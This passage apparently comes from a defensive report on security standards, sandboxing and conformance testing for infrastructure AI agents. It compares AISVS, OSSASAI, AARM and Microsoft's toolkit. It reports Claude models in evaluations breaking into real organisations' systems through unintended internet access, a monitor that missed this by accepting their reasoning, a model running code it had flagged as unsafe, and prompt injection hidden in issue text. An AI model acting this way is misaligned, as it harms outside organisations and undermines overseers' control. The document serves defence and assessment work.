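An assessor can't fully assess a managed service against draft 2 if the customer can't inspect the service's isolation. She can run the network and credential tests from inside the sandbox, but she can't examine the provider's host. In Ross and Pillitteri's scheme, the finding "other than satisfied" may mean that the assessor couldn't get enough information. A report should distinguish this from a failed test, because the remedies differ.

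NIST uses the term "inherited control" for a safeguard that another party runs. The customer could rely on an independent assessment of the provider, which may go deeper than her own because its cost is spread over many customers. She still has to compare the provider's settings with her needs, since NIST warns that two controls with the same identifier may use different values. An exception to draft 2 could allow such an assessment if it names the service, the settings and the date, but the provider's promise alone shouldn't be enough.

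**An emergency that needs wider access** is difficult to define for the example agent, which only works when something has gone wrong. If every open alert counted as an emergency, the exception would apply whenever the agent was working. An engineer, not the agent, should declare the emergency and record which permission the agent needs and when that permission expires. Drafts 2 to 4 stay in force. If the permission allows unreviewed changes to production, the agent is at Level 3 until it expires, so the operator must have prepared the backups and the cap on changes beforehand. If the operator has not, an engineer makes the repair instead. To test the exception, the assessor requests a temporary permission on a dummy deployment and tries to use it after it has expired.

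The payment card standard has a comparable exception. PCI SSC's *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach* explains that an organisation may use a substitute control if a documented technical or business constraint keeps it from meeting a requirement as stated. It can't use one to retroactively excuse a task it failed to perform. Writing down the reason for emergency access the following week would be much like such an excuse.

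### Whether checklists reward paperwork

An operator with good documents may do better in an assessment than one with good controls. PCI SSC warns that if documentation is incomplete, an assessor may be unable to confirm that a control exists and works, so a well-protected agent could fail. Collecting evidence such as screenshots also leaves engineers less time to fix faults. Once the requirements are public, operators can prepare for the expected test and neglect related risks. Wang and colleagues' tool-call checks stopped far less harm after the researchers adapted the scenarios to those checks.

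Tests that can fail answer part of this objection, because a document can't block a connection. Automation reduces the work of testing. NIST (2016) describes automated checks that compare a system's desired state or behaviour with its actual one, and an operator could run the tests for drafts 1, 3 and 4 every day. PCI SSC also requires assessors to be independent, so someone who helped design a control can't assess it.

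Some of the paperwork is necessary for the test. Without a written allowlist, no destination is "unlisted", and without a record of an emergency, nobody can tell a temporary permission from a forgotten one. The objection is strongest against requirements that can be met with a document alone. A drafter can find these by imagining an operator who has written every document and switched off every control. That operator would fail drafts 1 to 5 but meet the rule requiring a reason to keep each unused permission, because they could write "may be needed in an outage" beside every permission.

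## What published standards and official guidance require

An operator doesn't have to write every requirement from scratch, because four published documents already set requirements for AI agents.

- The *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard* (AISVS), from OWASP, covers AI systems of all kinds, from training data to retirement.
- The *Open Security Standard for Agentic Systems* (OSSASAI), from GenSecAI, covers agents that act through tools.
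- AARM's *Conformance Requirements* apply to systems that check an agent's actions before they happen.
- Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT) is software that makes such checks. Microsoft's *AGT Conformance* lists what an implementation must do to claim a conformance level.

Some of these requirements concern the execution environment, which includes the sandbox, accounts and network around the agent. Others concern a policy layer, software that checks each tool call and allows or blocks it. When an agent has a shell, the policy layer can check the command that starts a script but may not detect what the script then does.

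| | AISVS | OSSASAI | AARM | AGT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | OWASP | GenSecAI | AARM working group | Microsoft |
| Status | Stable version 1.0 | Early draft, version 0.2.0 | Published, no version stated | Conformance rules 1.0; rules on execution are a draft of 17 May 2026 |
| Form | 191 requirements in 12 chapters | 24 controls in 7 domains | 9 requirements | 17 requirements and nine test files |
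| Levels | Three, chosen by risk | Three, chosen by risk | Core and Extended | Baseline, Standard and Advanced |
| Who checks | Developers, testers or auditors | The operator at Level 1, a third party at Level 3 | AARM reports on submitted evidence | The claimant runs the tests |
| Permissions | Authorisation while the agent runs | Least privilege for tools | Least privilege recommended | A policy decision on every tool call |
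| Execution | Isolation of tools | Sandbox for untrusted contexts, from Level 2 | None | Four privilege rings, at Advanced |
| Credentials | Rotation on a schedule | Protection of stored secrets | Narrow scope recommended | A signing key for each agent, from Standard |
| Network | List of permitted tool servers | Outbound limits, from Level 2 | None | Limits for each ring, at Advanced |
| Infrastructure changes | Human approval for high-impact actions | Approval or policy limits for high-risk actions, from Level 2 | A policy decision before each action | A policy decision before each tool call |
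| Evidence of use | One consultancy's account | None found | None found | Four outside organisations listed |

The AISVS entries on safeguards are examples from its chapters on agents and tools, not a full list.

### What AISVS asks of an infrastructure agent

OWASP modelled AISVS on its older standard for web applications and wants every requirement to be verifiable, testable and implementable. AISVS leaves governance and risk assessment to other frameworks. The chapters that matter most for an infrastructure agent are chapter 4 (infrastructure, configuration and deployment), chapter 5 (access control and identity), chapter 9 (agents and the software that coordinates them) and chapter 10 (the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, a common way of connecting agents to tools).

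Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, an overview for the assurance company LRQA, lists the main subjects of the last two. The agent chapter includes budgets for each run, circuit breakers, human approval for high-impact actions, isolation of tools and a kill switch. A budget would stop the example agent from restarting its deployment all night, and the approval rule would cover a repair in production. The operator still has to decide whether a staging restart counts as high-impact.

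The MCP chapter applies if the example agent's gateway uses that protocol. Its controls include a list of permitted tool servers, a check of the access token on every request, permissions for individual tools, and screening of tool output for planted instructions before the model reads it. The token check works regardless of what the model does. Screening is less dependable, as Goel's experiment with a content filter suggested.

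Requirement C9.4.3 reads, "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." It sets no maximum interval, so a yearly schedule satisfies it as well as a daily one. If a theft is equally likely at any moment, a thief can use a stolen credential for six months on average under the yearly schedule and for 12 hours under the daily one. Both figures assume that the old credential stops working when the operator issues a new one. The requirement doesn't specify this either, so an operator could rotate credentials on schedule for years while a stolen copy stayed valid.

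OWASP supplements the requirements with a research wiki that describes the threat behind each one, the steps and evidence for an audit, and gaps in available tools. The wiki has useful advice for assessors, but a system can meet a requirement without following it. A customer who wants a firm limit therefore has to put it in the contract.

That contract should also state the version. OWASP locks each release, but even a minor new version can add, remove or materially change requirements. An identifier without a version refers to the latest text, so "C9.4.3" could change meaning during a three-year contract. OWASP's preferred form, "v1.0-C9.4.3", prevents this.

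AISVS assigns each requirement to one of three levels:

- Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, including internal tools.
- Level 2 is for production systems, and for those that handle personal data or make consequential decisions.
- Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, regulated industries and other likely targets of sophisticated attacks.

The example agent reads production logs that may contain customer data. This points to Level 2, the minimum that OWASP recommends for most production systems, even though an internal tool might otherwise seem to need only Level 1. The level descriptions don't mention what an agent has permission to change, so two agents in the same company could have the same target level even if only one can delete databases.

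*付録 C*, an appendix on AI-assisted coding, contains three requirements for AI-written infrastructure files and deployment workflows. Level 1 requires the organisation to identify and track them. Level 2 adds "appropriate review and approval" before they run, and Level 3 adds security checks at least as strict as those for application code. The appendix is a Japanese translation and may differ from the stable text.

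The example agent's pull requests fit the Level 2 rule, because the account that opens a request can't merge it. Under the Level 1 rule alone, the agent could apply its own configuration as long as someone could tell where it came from. These three requirements cover only generated files and workflows. PocketOS lost its database through a direct API call, which reviewing configuration files would not have caught.

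### Requirements on the execution environment

OSSASAI covers the agent's environment more fully than AARM does. GenSecAI's *Tool Blast Radius* sets out four controls on what an agent can do through its tools.

| Control | What it requires | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| TB-01 | Minimal access to files, commands, network destinations and connected services | 1 to 3 |
| TB-02 | Explicit approval or "hardened policy constraints" for high-risk actions | 2 and 3 |
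| TB-03 | A sandbox for untrusted contexts | 2 and 3 |
| TB-04 | Limits on outbound channels, with secrets blocked by default | 2 and 3 |

TB-01 requires least privilege at every level, but an assessor needs a way to recognise "minimal" access. GenSecAI proposes comparing the agent's permissions with a baseline, so the result depends on who wrote the baseline. One of the sample checks searches permission names for "system", "all" and "full". It would flag a permission called "install", which contains "all", and miss one called "admin". The policies the cloud API enforces are better evidence.

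TB-02 classifies running a shell command as high-risk. If the example agent runs 60 commands in an investigation, an engineer would have to approve each one unless the operator uses policy constraints. GenSecAI doesn't define how strong these constraints must be. Its sample configuration automatically allows small edits in certain folders and requires approval for commands that match listed text patterns, such as one form of the command for deleting a folder. Chen and Lin's tests of denylists suggest that such patterns would miss other commands with the same effect. The operator could reasonably count the sandbox and the restricted cloud role as the constraint, since both limit every command.

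The sandbox requirement, TB-03, has a larger gap. Its examples of untrusted contexts are public channels, messages from unknown users and web browsing. The example agent starts from the operator's own alert, so its session might count as trusted even though the logs it reads contain text from strangers. The sample configuration sandboxes every session except the operator's main one, which makes this mistake easy. OSSASAI's general specification, however, classifies data retrieved from outside systems as untrusted. An operator who applies that classification to TB-03 would sandbox the example agent, and a drafter could remove the ambiguity by naming logs in the control.

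OSSASAI doesn't specify how strong the sandbox must be. GenSecAI assumes that the operating system's kernel works correctly and is uncompromised, which removes the main reason to prefer a virtual machine to a well-configured container. The guidance for Level 3 uses a container and mentions gVisor and Firecracker as stronger options, but OSSASAI doesn't require the example agent's operator to use either.

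TB-04 combines two protections that need separate tests. In one sample test, the agent tries to send a file containing a dummy key to an outside site, and the test passes if the system either blocks the request or removes the key. The site isn't on the sample allowlist, so the request is blocked whether or not the filter detects the key. The sample filter would miss it, because it matches API keys of at least 20 characters and the dummy has 17. To test the filter, an assessor has to send the dummy key to a permitted destination.

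Microsoft's toolkit adds limits on the environment only at its highest level. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), a draft specification, sorts agents into four "rings" modelled on the privilege levels of a processor. These are the default limits:

| Ring | Permitted actions | Network | Files | New processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Administration | Open | All | Yes |
| 1 | Irreversible changes | Open | All | Yes |
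| 2 | Reversible changes | Allowlist | Granted paths | Yes |
| 3 | Reading | None | None | No |

A new agent starts in Ring 3. It moves to Ring 2 with a trust score above 0.60, and to Ring 1 with a score above 0.95 and the agreement of other participants. Ring 0 is closed to agents unless a human engineer vouches for the operation. An agent can also request temporary access to a higher ring, for five minutes by default and an hour at most.

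Reading logs is a Ring 3 action, but the example agent would need Ring 2 to run its diagnostic scripts, because Ring 3 can't start processes. The default rings also bundle permissions that a task may need separately. An agent that has to make one irreversible change enters Ring 1, which also gives it access to the whole file system and the network. Least privilege bases permissions on the agent's task, but the trust score measures its reputation. A highly trusted agent that only reads logs doesn't need open network access, which a planted instruction could exploit.

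Microsoft's draft also treats an empty allowlist as permission to contact every destination, the opposite of default-deny egress. An operator who removes the last entry to cut off the network would open it instead. The draft's rule that every failed check must end in denial doesn't cover this case, because an empty list isn't a failed check. An assessor should therefore repeat the network test with an empty allowlist.

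The draft's rate limits protect the system from overload more than from bad decisions. Ring 3 allows five requests a second, or 18,000 an hour, and Ring 2 allows 20 a second. Neither limit would stop the example agent from restarting its deployment every few minutes. Preventing that requires a specific cap on restarts.

If the component that should stop the agent doesn't respond to the kill switch, the system records that termination failed but still removes the agent from the kill switch's register, as it does after a success. An operator who sees only that someone pressed the switch may believe the agent has stopped. Responders have to read the result and be ready to revoke the agent's cloud access another way.

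### Requirements on a policy layer

AARM concentrates on the moment before an action happens. Its six Core requirements oblige a system to do the following:

1. Intercept every action the agent starts, with no way around the control.
2. Keep track of the agent's purpose, its earlier actions and the current task.
3. Compare each action with a policy and with the agent's stated intent.
4. Be able to allow, deny, modify, "step up" or defer an action.
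5. Produce a receipt for each decision that reveals later tampering.
6. Bind each receipt cryptographically to the agent's identity.

Microsoft uses the same five decisions and links the last two to human approval. Its Baseline level likewise requires interception and tamper-evident records. It also requires denial when the policy check hits an error, and it doesn't let a more specific policy loosen a prohibition in the policy above it. Such a layer would check the example agent's request to restart staging against the policy before the request reached the restart service, and an engineer could later see which rule had allowed it.

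How much this protects depends on what counts as an action. Suppose the example agent calls its shell tool to run a script, and the script uses a stray administrator token to delete a database. Microsoft's wording covers "every tool call", but the shell command is a single tool call, so the policy layer may approve it without checking the deletion. AARM's phrase, "every agent-initiated action", is broader, and an assessor could read it to include the deletion. But the system would need to control the script's network connections or the cloud API to intercept it.

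On the narrower reading, an agent could meet AARM's Core requirements while running in a container that holds an administrator's token. Least privilege appears only among the three Extended requirements, as a SHOULD, and none of the nine requirements mentions a sandbox or network limits. The policy layer would still be useful for an agent with a few fixed tools and no shell, because each tool call corresponds to one known operation. An infrastructure agent also needs limits enforced by its environment.

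AARM's comparison of actions with the agent's intent could catch some overreach that a list of permitted actions would miss. An agent investigating staging has no obvious reason to open the payroll database, even if a forgotten permission allows it. But two assessors may disagree about whether a restart fits the purpose "investigate the errors". Microsoft's rule that the same input and policy must always produce the same decision is much easier to test, since an assessor only has to repeat a request. However, a badly written policy can follow this rule and still approve the same harmful request every time. A system could satisfy both documents by treating the stated intent as part of the input, provided the component that judges intent does so consistently.

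Both schemes call for records that reveal tampering. AGT uses a chain of hashes, in which each record contains a fingerprint of the one before, so if someone changes an old record, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next. An intruder who controls the whole log could still hide a change by recalculating every later fingerprint. Storing the latest fingerprint somewhere the intruder can't reach would expose this, but Microsoft's draft makes that optional. The example agent's operator should treat it as compulsory.

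AGT's Standard level gives each agent a signing key that must never leave the agent's process. The key shows which agent sent a message and need not give access to a cloud account. A hijacked agent could sign messages with it, and a script that could read the process's memory could copy it. Running scripts in a separate sandbox prevents the copying. The Advanced level requires the key to be in protected hardware, which also prevents copying, but a hijacked agent could still use it.

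The toolkit also contains threat detectors. According to Microsoft's *OWASP LLM Top10 Mapping*, it has some means of detecting nine of the ten risks on a well-known OWASP list. For six of the ten, however, the detectors are separate utilities that Microsoft has not connected to the process that enforces decisions. Operators cannot assume that detecting these six risks will block them unless someone connects the detectors to that process.

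### How an operator claims conformance

GenSecAI asks for more independent evidence at higher levels. Level 1 needs only a self-assessment and an automated audit. Level 2 requires automated verification and a configuration review, and Level 3 requires a complete audit trail and a third-party assessment.

GenSecAI is unclear about exceptions. It tells operators to document any exception and justify the risk, but it also forbids them to claim a level whose requirements they don't meet. An operator might think that a well-justified exception preserves the claim, and a customer might disagree. A standard can avoid this dispute by listing the permitted exceptions under each requirement.

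AARM has a more formal procedure. The applicant compiles evidence for each requirement, contacts the working group, submits the package and waits up to 14 days for a report. The system must already be running real agent workloads in production, which makes the evidence more realistic but means a cautious buyer can't insist on an AARM report before an agent's first use in production. The Extended level calls for all nine requirements, although the last three are marked only SHOULD. Under Bradner's definition of that word, an applicant with good reasons could decline one of the three and still argue that it had complied.

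An AGT claim depends on tests that the claimant runs. Microsoft supplies nine files of automated tests, each with references to the rule it checks. The claimant runs the tests for its level, links to the results and proposes an entry in the project's public list of adopters. The results can stay confidential between the claimant and the project's maintainers. The claimant must have one deployment, which can be a trial. For the Advanced level, the claimant also supplies measurements from the protected hardware, a sample of the audit log and proof that the signing key never left the hardware.

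The list of conforming software raises doubts about how strictly Microsoft applies the levels. Standard covers six specifications, including the one for audit records that even Baseline requires. Microsoft lists its TypeScript and .NET versions at Standard, but with tests for only three specifications and two specifications respectively, and neither entry mentions audit records. The entries may be abbreviated, but a buyer should ask for the full results. Microsoft's Python version is listed at Advanced with all nine test files, but the May draft says the reference implementation doesn't enforce quarantine, the temporary isolation of misbehaving agents. The draft requires functions that place an agent in quarantine and report its status, but software can provide these without isolating anything.

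OWASP suggests using AISVS as a design checklist, in automated and manual security tests, and when comparing suppliers, but its overview describes no procedure for awarding a level. A supplier's claim of "AISVS Level 2" may mean that an outside auditor tested every requirement or that its own developers filled in a form, so the customer has to ask who checked, which version of the standard they used and what evidence they kept.

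There is little evidence that any of the four is in use. Microsoft names four outside organisations, two at Standard and two at Baseline, and describes one of them as in production. Blueinfy's *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026) reports that the consultancy gives clients questionnaires based on AISVS while they are designing their systems. Blueinfy says the questionnaires reduce redesigns and repair work, but it gives no figures and has a commercial interest in such assessments. GenSecAI's guide to applying OSSASAI to one agent runtime, OpenClaw, shows how the controls translate into settings but does not show that anyone has deployed them.

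### Official guidance and legal force

Six government cyber agencies from five countries issued joint guidance on 1 May 2026. It is advice, not a conformance standard, so an organisation can use it to choose safeguards but can't claim a conformance level by following it. A customer who wants to hold a supplier to it would first have to turn each recommendation into a testable requirement.

NIST is working on agents through its AI Agent Standards Initiative, a set of control overlays, and a project on agent identity. An overlay adapts an existing catalogue of controls to one kind of system. For agents, it could select the relevant controls and fill in values that NIST's general catalogue leaves to each organisation. The identity project concerns how a service can tell an agent from the person it acts for, a problem the example agent's operator has already met.

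None of the four conformance schemes cites a law or procurement rule that makes it compulsory. Microsoft matches AGT's levels to parts of the EU's AI Act, American health privacy rules and the US government's scheme for approving cloud services, but it calls the comparison indicative and leaves the legal judgement to the user's lawyers. For instance, tamper-evident records may help a company show that it keeps legally required logs, but a regulator could still find that the logs lack the necessary information.

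An overlay from NIST might become legally binding more easily. NIST's general catalogue states that its controls are mandatory for US federal information systems, and rules for AI agents could be added to that existing duty. Private companies are more likely to encounter these documents in contracts that specify a document, its version and a level.

### What an operator still has to define

The four documents agree on the general direction. They all want a check outside the model before an agent takes a risky action, and a record of what the agent did. They also all treat excessive permissions as a danger, although AARM only recommends removing them. Their wording often leaves the decisive value open, and an operator can supply it in a contract or an internal policy. Suitable values for the example agent might be these:

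| Wording | Value for the example agent |
|---|---|
| "a defined schedule" (AISVS) | At least once every 24 hours, with the old credential revoked at once |
| "minimal network egress" (OSSASAI) | The three destinations on the runtime's allowlist, and none for the script sandbox |
| "untrusted contexts" (OSSASAI) | Every session that reads logs, whoever started it |
| "every agent-initiated action" (AARM) | Includes changes made by any program the agent starts |
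| "appropriate review" (AISVS appendix) | A person other than the requester approves the exact change |

A general standard can't specify all these values, because an agent that compiles software needs different network destinations from one that reads logs. It could still set outer limits, such as a maximum rotation interval that would suit almost any agent, and require for all agents that an empty allowlist permits nothing.

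Other gaps need new requirements. Neither AARM's nine requirements nor AGT's 17 mentions backups that the agent can't delete. Microsoft's draft requires the system to undo completed steps in reverse order when a later step fails, but that works only if every step can be undone, and it doesn't help when a deletion succeeds as requested. Both lists also omit the systems an agent can reach through a permitted service, which is how OpenAI's agents got onto the internet.

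The documents also place requirements on different parties. AARM and AGT address the system that makes the policy decisions, so a supplier can often conform without knowing which databases a customer has. OSSASAI's level depends partly on how the operator deploys the agent, including its users, data and network exposure. Even if the example agent's developer advertises an AGT level, the operator still has to restrict the cloud role, separate the script sandbox and keep the production backups in another account.

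## How conformance is tested and what a pass shows

An assessor can read an operator's documents, inspect the settings, try a forbidden action, have skilled people attack the system, or rely on software that continuously rejects bad settings. A system that passes under one method may fail under another. Draft 4, which requires every connection to an unlisted destination to be blocked, shows how the methods differ.

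| Method | What the assessor does for draft 4 | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | Reads the allowlist and the supplier's description of the network | A system that behaves differently from its description |
| Configuration inspection | Reads the firewall and proxy rules in force | A route those rules don't cover, or a fault in the software that applies them |
| Test of a forbidden action | Tries to reach her own server from inside the sandbox | Routes she didn't try, and later changes |
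| Adversarial assessment | Gives testers a week to get dummy data out by any means | Flaws that take more time, skill or access than the testers had |
| Continuous enforcement | Confirms that the cluster rejects sandboxes with forbidden settings | Anything the rules don't mention |

A document review can give the wrong result if the documentation is inaccurate. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, Amazon Web Services (AWS) described one sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access", but programs inside could still look up public domain names. AWS told the researcher who reported this that it would change the description, not the behaviour. An assessor who relied on the original description would have passed the sandbox under draft 4, but she would have failed it if she had looked up a name in her own domain from inside.

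Inspecting settings is sometimes the only practical method. An assessor can't try every action that a cloud role might permit, but she can read the role's policies. When a boundary should block a connection, trying to connect to her own server gives better evidence than reading the settings, provided she has first confirmed from another machine that the server responds.

### Continuous enforcement in Kubernetes

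An admission policy keeps working after the assessor has left, because the API server applies it to every new sandbox. Kubernetes Agent Sandbox's *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* gives an example for an extension that adds sandboxes to Kubernetes as a separate kind of object. The API server rejects any sandbox whose definition doesn't name gVisor as its runtime. It also enforces these rules:

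- No container may run as root, have administrator privileges, keep any kernel capabilities or change kernel settings.
- The sandbox may not use the host's folders, processes, network or ports.
- It may not receive a Kubernetes service token, even if someone adds one by hand as a volume.
- Every container needs a processor limit and a memory limit.
- On Google's platform, the sandbox must run on machines set up for gVisor.

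The rules apply to every container in the sandbox, including those that run briefly at start-up, so nobody can hide a privileged container there.

The developers supply an automated test with 18 sandbox definitions. In their sample run, the API server accepted the one compliant definition and rejected the other 17, each written to break a different rule. The run took about seven seconds and did not need a full cluster, so an operator can repeat it after every edit to the policy. The test does not start any sandboxes, so a pass shows that the API server rejects these noncompliant definitions, but not whether gVisor would contain a hostile script.

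The policy also leaves gaps that the example agent's operator has to close. It covers only sandbox objects, so an account that can create an ordinary deployment could run the same program without these limits. It doesn't require a read-only file system or an egress allowlist. Sandboxes already running when the operator installed the policy continue as before, because an admission policy checks requests rather than existing objects.

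Two of the rules also need a test from inside a running sandbox. The runtime rule checks only a name, and an administrator could have mistakenly named an ordinary container runtime "gvisor", so the assessor must check which kernel handles a script's system calls. The assessor should also try to contact the cloud metadata service, because on some platforms a container with its own network can still reach it, even though the documentation says that forbidding the host's network effectively blocks it.

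### Testing denied access before each run

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes what happened when nobody made such an attempt. Claude models were doing exercises that asked them to break into fictional companies. According to their prompts, they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the environments, had left access open. The models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, they reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

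According to CyberScoop, Irregular acknowledged that internet access had been "unintentionally made available". Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, and that Irregular stressed this was not a sandbox escape. The models reached outside systems through an open connection, so a stronger virtual machine would not have helped.

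No check confirmed that the network was closed. Anthropic writes that carefully validating every internet access path before the evaluations would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company adds that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

Watching what agents do is a poor substitute for testing the environment directly. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs and found unauthorised access in six of them. A random sample of 300 of those runs would have had only about a 1.3% chance of including any of the six. A single connection attempt from inside a misconfigured environment would probably have shown that the network was open.

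The July review also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. In a later assessment, Anthropic explains that an AI agent had done the searching and had overlooked the set of transcripts containing the incident, which came from environments with internet access. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, found no further case of similar or worse severity.

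The later assessment also places more blame on the models. In July, Anthropic had attributed their behaviour mainly to a false belief that everything was simulated. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that belief and they pursued the task recklessly. One group of new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the most serious of these cases because it also accepted the reasoning. Anthropic still believes none of the incidents would have happened in properly isolated environments.

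Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. By default, the sandbox can connect only to the model's API, and the API key stays outside the sandbox. Before an evaluation, the model under test should also try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. Partners should confirm that each exercise is solvable, because agents given an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it. Prompts should give instructions, such as not to use the internet, instead of claiming that there is no internet.

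For the example agent, the program that starts each session can make a similar check before the model receives any text.

1. It creates the runtime's environment and the script sandbox from the definitions for this session.
2. It confirms that permitted connections work. The runtime must reach the tool gateway, and the script sandbox must accept a connection from the runtime.
3. From inside each environment, it tries to reach the operator's own outside server, the cloud metadata service and the Kubernetes API. It also looks up an outside name.
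4. If a forbidden attempt succeeds, or the check can't finish, it deletes both environments and alerts an engineer.

The attempts must come from the user account and network that the agent will use, or they might test different rules. A long session needs periodic checks, since someone may change the firewall after the session starts.

### What penetration testers found

A fixed set of attempts covers only the routes its author thought of. In an adversarial assessment, testers look for others. Two sources from 2026 report such assessments of AI agents.

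*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that IBM Research carried out on proprietary products in 2025. The first product was an assistant that diagnoses faults reported on GitHub and proposes repairs. The testers had its source code and attacked a copy outside production. The second was a platform on which customers build and publish their own agents. The testers checked whether a legitimate customer could gain more access than an agent was meant to have.

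NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* summarises six months of assessments by the company's AI red team. The agents ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time, and most of them took requests through a chat service.

| Missing control | What the testers found |
|---|---|
| Limits on who may use the agent | NVIDIA calls this the most common failure. Some agents held one person's credentials but answered anyone authorised on the internal network. |
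| Limits on what the agent can run | The GitHub assistant's command filter allowed commands that could start forbidden ones. The platform ran customers' code without restriction. NVIDIA found the same type of weakness. |
| Isolation | The GitHub assistant's container could reach storage with copies of other repositories. On the platform, data remained after a container ended, so one user might see another's files. |
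| Egress limits | Both IBM tests and NVIDIA's assessments found agents with open outbound connections. |
| Protection of secrets | The platform's containers held certificates and details of internal services. NVIDIA found access tokens in files and environment variables. |
| Informed approval | The GitHub assistant's developers treated a user's tag on a fault report as consent to everything the agent did. The user saw a formatted page, while the model read the raw text, which could contain hidden instructions. |
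| Monitoring | Existing systems didn't flag the activity, because it came from trusted internal services. |

Neither product's developers had relied on prompts alone. The GitHub assistant's team trusted its command filter and cloud infrastructure that had safely hosted other software, while the platform's team expected customers to add safeguards before production. The platform's model identified one request as potentially unsafe but ran the code anyway. Customers could also run their own code through a debugging function that bypassed the model.

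NVIDIA also reports that agents were much harder to test when they ignored unauthorised users. Egress limits forced its testers to do everything through the agent, which was slower and less reliable, but they still often obtained secrets through the chat window. An agent could therefore pass draft 4 and still give away a credential, so the operator also needs draft 3, which keeps usable credentials out of the agent's environment.

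None of the five drafts limits who may use the agent, so tests based on them would miss NVIDIA's most common finding. A sixth could read, "The operator MUST ensure that the agent acts only on requests from people and alert systems on a written list." To test it, the assessor has a colleague who isn't on the list send a harmless request, and the agent fails if it acts on the request.

These findings show which mistakes to look for, but not how common they are. Eykholt and colleagues tested two systems, before the current generation of models, and report no retest after repairs. NVIDIA describes recurring failures in the agents its team exploited, but does not say what share of all agents had each one. It also recommends its own sandbox, OpenShell. Both organisations found missing egress limits and unrestricted code execution, which is a good reason to test for them first.

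Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed the February 2026 design of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. By default, its main session ran outside any sandbox and with the user's rights, so a hijacked agent could change its own settings. The project also claimed formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets a specification, for several components. The repository with the details had disappeared, so an assessor couldn't examine the proofs or count them as evidence.

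### Scoring a sandbox layer by layer

Sandboxes are not easy to compare using a list of test results. The *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, released in March 2026, divides a sandbox into seven layers and scores the strength of each from 0 to 4.

- **0:** Nothing enforces a limit.
- **1:** A limit exists, but a program in the sandbox can get around it. Proxy settings in environment variables score 1.
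- **2:** Separate software enforces the limit. Programs inside can't avoid it, but the operator can change it from outside.
- **3:** The kernel enforces the limit, and not even the operator can loosen it during the session.
- **4:** Hardware enforces the limit, or the protected thing doesn't exist inside the sandbox, for example because it has no network device.

A separate score from 0 to 3 records how finely an operator can adjust each control. The example agent's design would receive these strength scores:

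| Layer | Control | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | gVisor | 3 |
| 2. Resource limits | Processor and memory limits in the host's kernel | 3 |
| 3. File system | Read-only system, scratch folder, no host folders | 3 |
| 4. Network | Firewall and proxy outside the agent's reach | 2 |
| 5. Credentials | Brokers outside the sandbox | 4 |
| 6. Actions | Admission policy that allows only the restart | 2 |
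| 7. Records | Tool calls and changes logged to a separate account | 2 |

The file system could score a 4 by itself, but a script that escaped from gVisor would also escape the file system limit. The taxonomy therefore caps the file system's score at that of the isolation it depends on. The brokers run elsewhere, so their score can be higher.

The network score is debatable. By the general definition, a firewall whose rules an administrator can change scores 2, but kernel firewalls score 3 in the taxonomy's list of mechanisms. The taxonomy's advice for doubtful cases is to choose the lower score.

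The taxonomy then derives a rating for each of seven threats. It counts data exfiltration, meaning the theft of data through an outside connection, as addressed if the file system, network and credential layers all score at least 2:

min(*S*₃, *S*₄, *S*₅) ≥ 2

The example agent scores 3, 2 and 4, and its lowest score, 2, just meets the threshold. If its operator had relied on proxy settings alone, the network score would have been 1 and the rating would have fallen to "partial".

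"Addressed" is weaker than it sounds, because the three scores don't cover what an agent can send over a permitted connection. The example agent could still put customer data into a pull request. "Partial" can mean very little, since a score of 2 on one layer is enough. A microVM with its own file system, an open network and a plaintext administrator's key would be rated "Partial". *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, georgebuilds's announcement of the project, calls this sort of setup the most common one and "a false sense of security".

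The example agent would reach the threshold for all seven threats, including the destruction of remote resources, even though its score for actions comes from a Kubernetes policy that can't stop a deletion through another company's API. The assessor therefore has to ask which APIs a score covers. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, also notes that no layer covers what happens after containment fails, such as revoking credentials, or how quickly an alert reaches a person.

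These scores for the example agent describe an untested design, and most of the taxonomy's own scores aren't based on testing either. The taxonomy launched with scores for 26 products, and TechRadar reports that nearly every score was inferred from documentation. The taxonomy labels its evidence and treats scores without hands-on testing as preliminary. A buyer can use them to choose products for testing, but a score of 4 based on a product page doesn't show that the product meets the criteria for that score.

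The project also offers a program that tests a sandbox from inside. For instance, it attempts direct connections to check whether a program can bypass the proxy. It can't read logs that the operator keeps elsewhere, and it gives no credential score if it finds no credentials to examine, so the example agent's brokers and audit logs would need separate tests.

### When the highest score is the wrong one

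Few products cover all seven layers, so the taxonomy recommends combining products and taking the highest score in each layer. In one of georgebuilds's examples, E2B, a cloud service that runs agents in microVMs, scores 1 for credentials because the agent can read secrets in its environment variables. Warden, a policy tool, scores 2, so the combination also scores 2.

A credential score of 2 is right only if the operator removes the secrets from the environment variables. Otherwise the agent can still read them there, even with Warden, and the combination should score 1. The lower score changes the exfiltration rating from "addressed" to "partial", given that the combined file system scores 4 and the network 2.

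The same applies to network traffic. Let *a* and *b* be the scores of two network controls:

- If all traffic must pass through both controls, the combined score is max(*a*, *b*), because a connection has to get past the stronger one.
- If traffic can take either route, the combined score is min(*a*, *b*), because the agent can choose the weaker one.

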